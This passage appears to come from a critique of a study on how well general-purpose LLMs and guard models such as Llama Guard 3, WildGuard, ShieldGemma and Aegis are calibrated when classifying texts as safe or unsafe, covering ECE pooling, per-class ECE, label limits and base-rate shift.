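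For every model, the stated confidences were better calibrated than the option probabilities but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. OLMo's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.040 with stated confidences and 0.127 with option probabilities. An operator who needs meaningful percentages might use the stated confidences, but the option probabilities would be better for choosing which texts to send to people.

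Pooling the benchmarks conceals large errors on individual ones. OLMo's ECE was 0.446 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items, and 0.039 on Aegis. Hu has a sound reason for pooling the items, because ECE on 200 items is biased upwards, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin when the items are pooled.

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, with values of 0.030 and 0.730 for Llama. These figures show which mistakes Llama makes, but they do not measure calibration. Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to a group of texts and 80% of them are unsafe, so it is well calibrated on that group. It labels every text unsafe with 0.8 confidence. Its accuracy is 100% on the unsafe texts, which leaves a gap of 0.2, and 0% on the safe texts, which leaves a gap of 0.8.

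The comparison with guard models leaves out Ethics, which their policies don't cover. The row for general-purpose models is an average.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guard models were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model, but WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names. The models are also small and from earlier generations, so the values are weak evidence of how well the strongest LLMs of 2026 are calibrated.

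The labels also limit the conclusions. Safety-Flag has one binary label per item and leaves out ToxiGen statements with a toxicity rating of 3 on the scale from 1 to 5. Models may be even more overconfident when measured against individual raters than against these labels. Suppose a model is 95% confident and matches 80% of the majority labels, and every label came from an eight-to-two vote. A randomly chosen rater would agree with the model 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, so its overconfidence would grow from 15 points to 27.

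Like precision, calibration on a balanced test set doesn't carry over to traffic in which harm is rare. Suppose 90% of test texts scored 0.9 are unsafe, which is odds of 9:1. If only 1% of live texts are unsafe, and the scores within each class are distributed as before, the odds shrink 99-fold to 1:11, so only about 8% of live texts scored 0.9 are unsafe. An operator can correct for this by shifting the log-odds, but needs an estimate of how common harm is, and that estimate depends on whether borderline texts count as unsafe.
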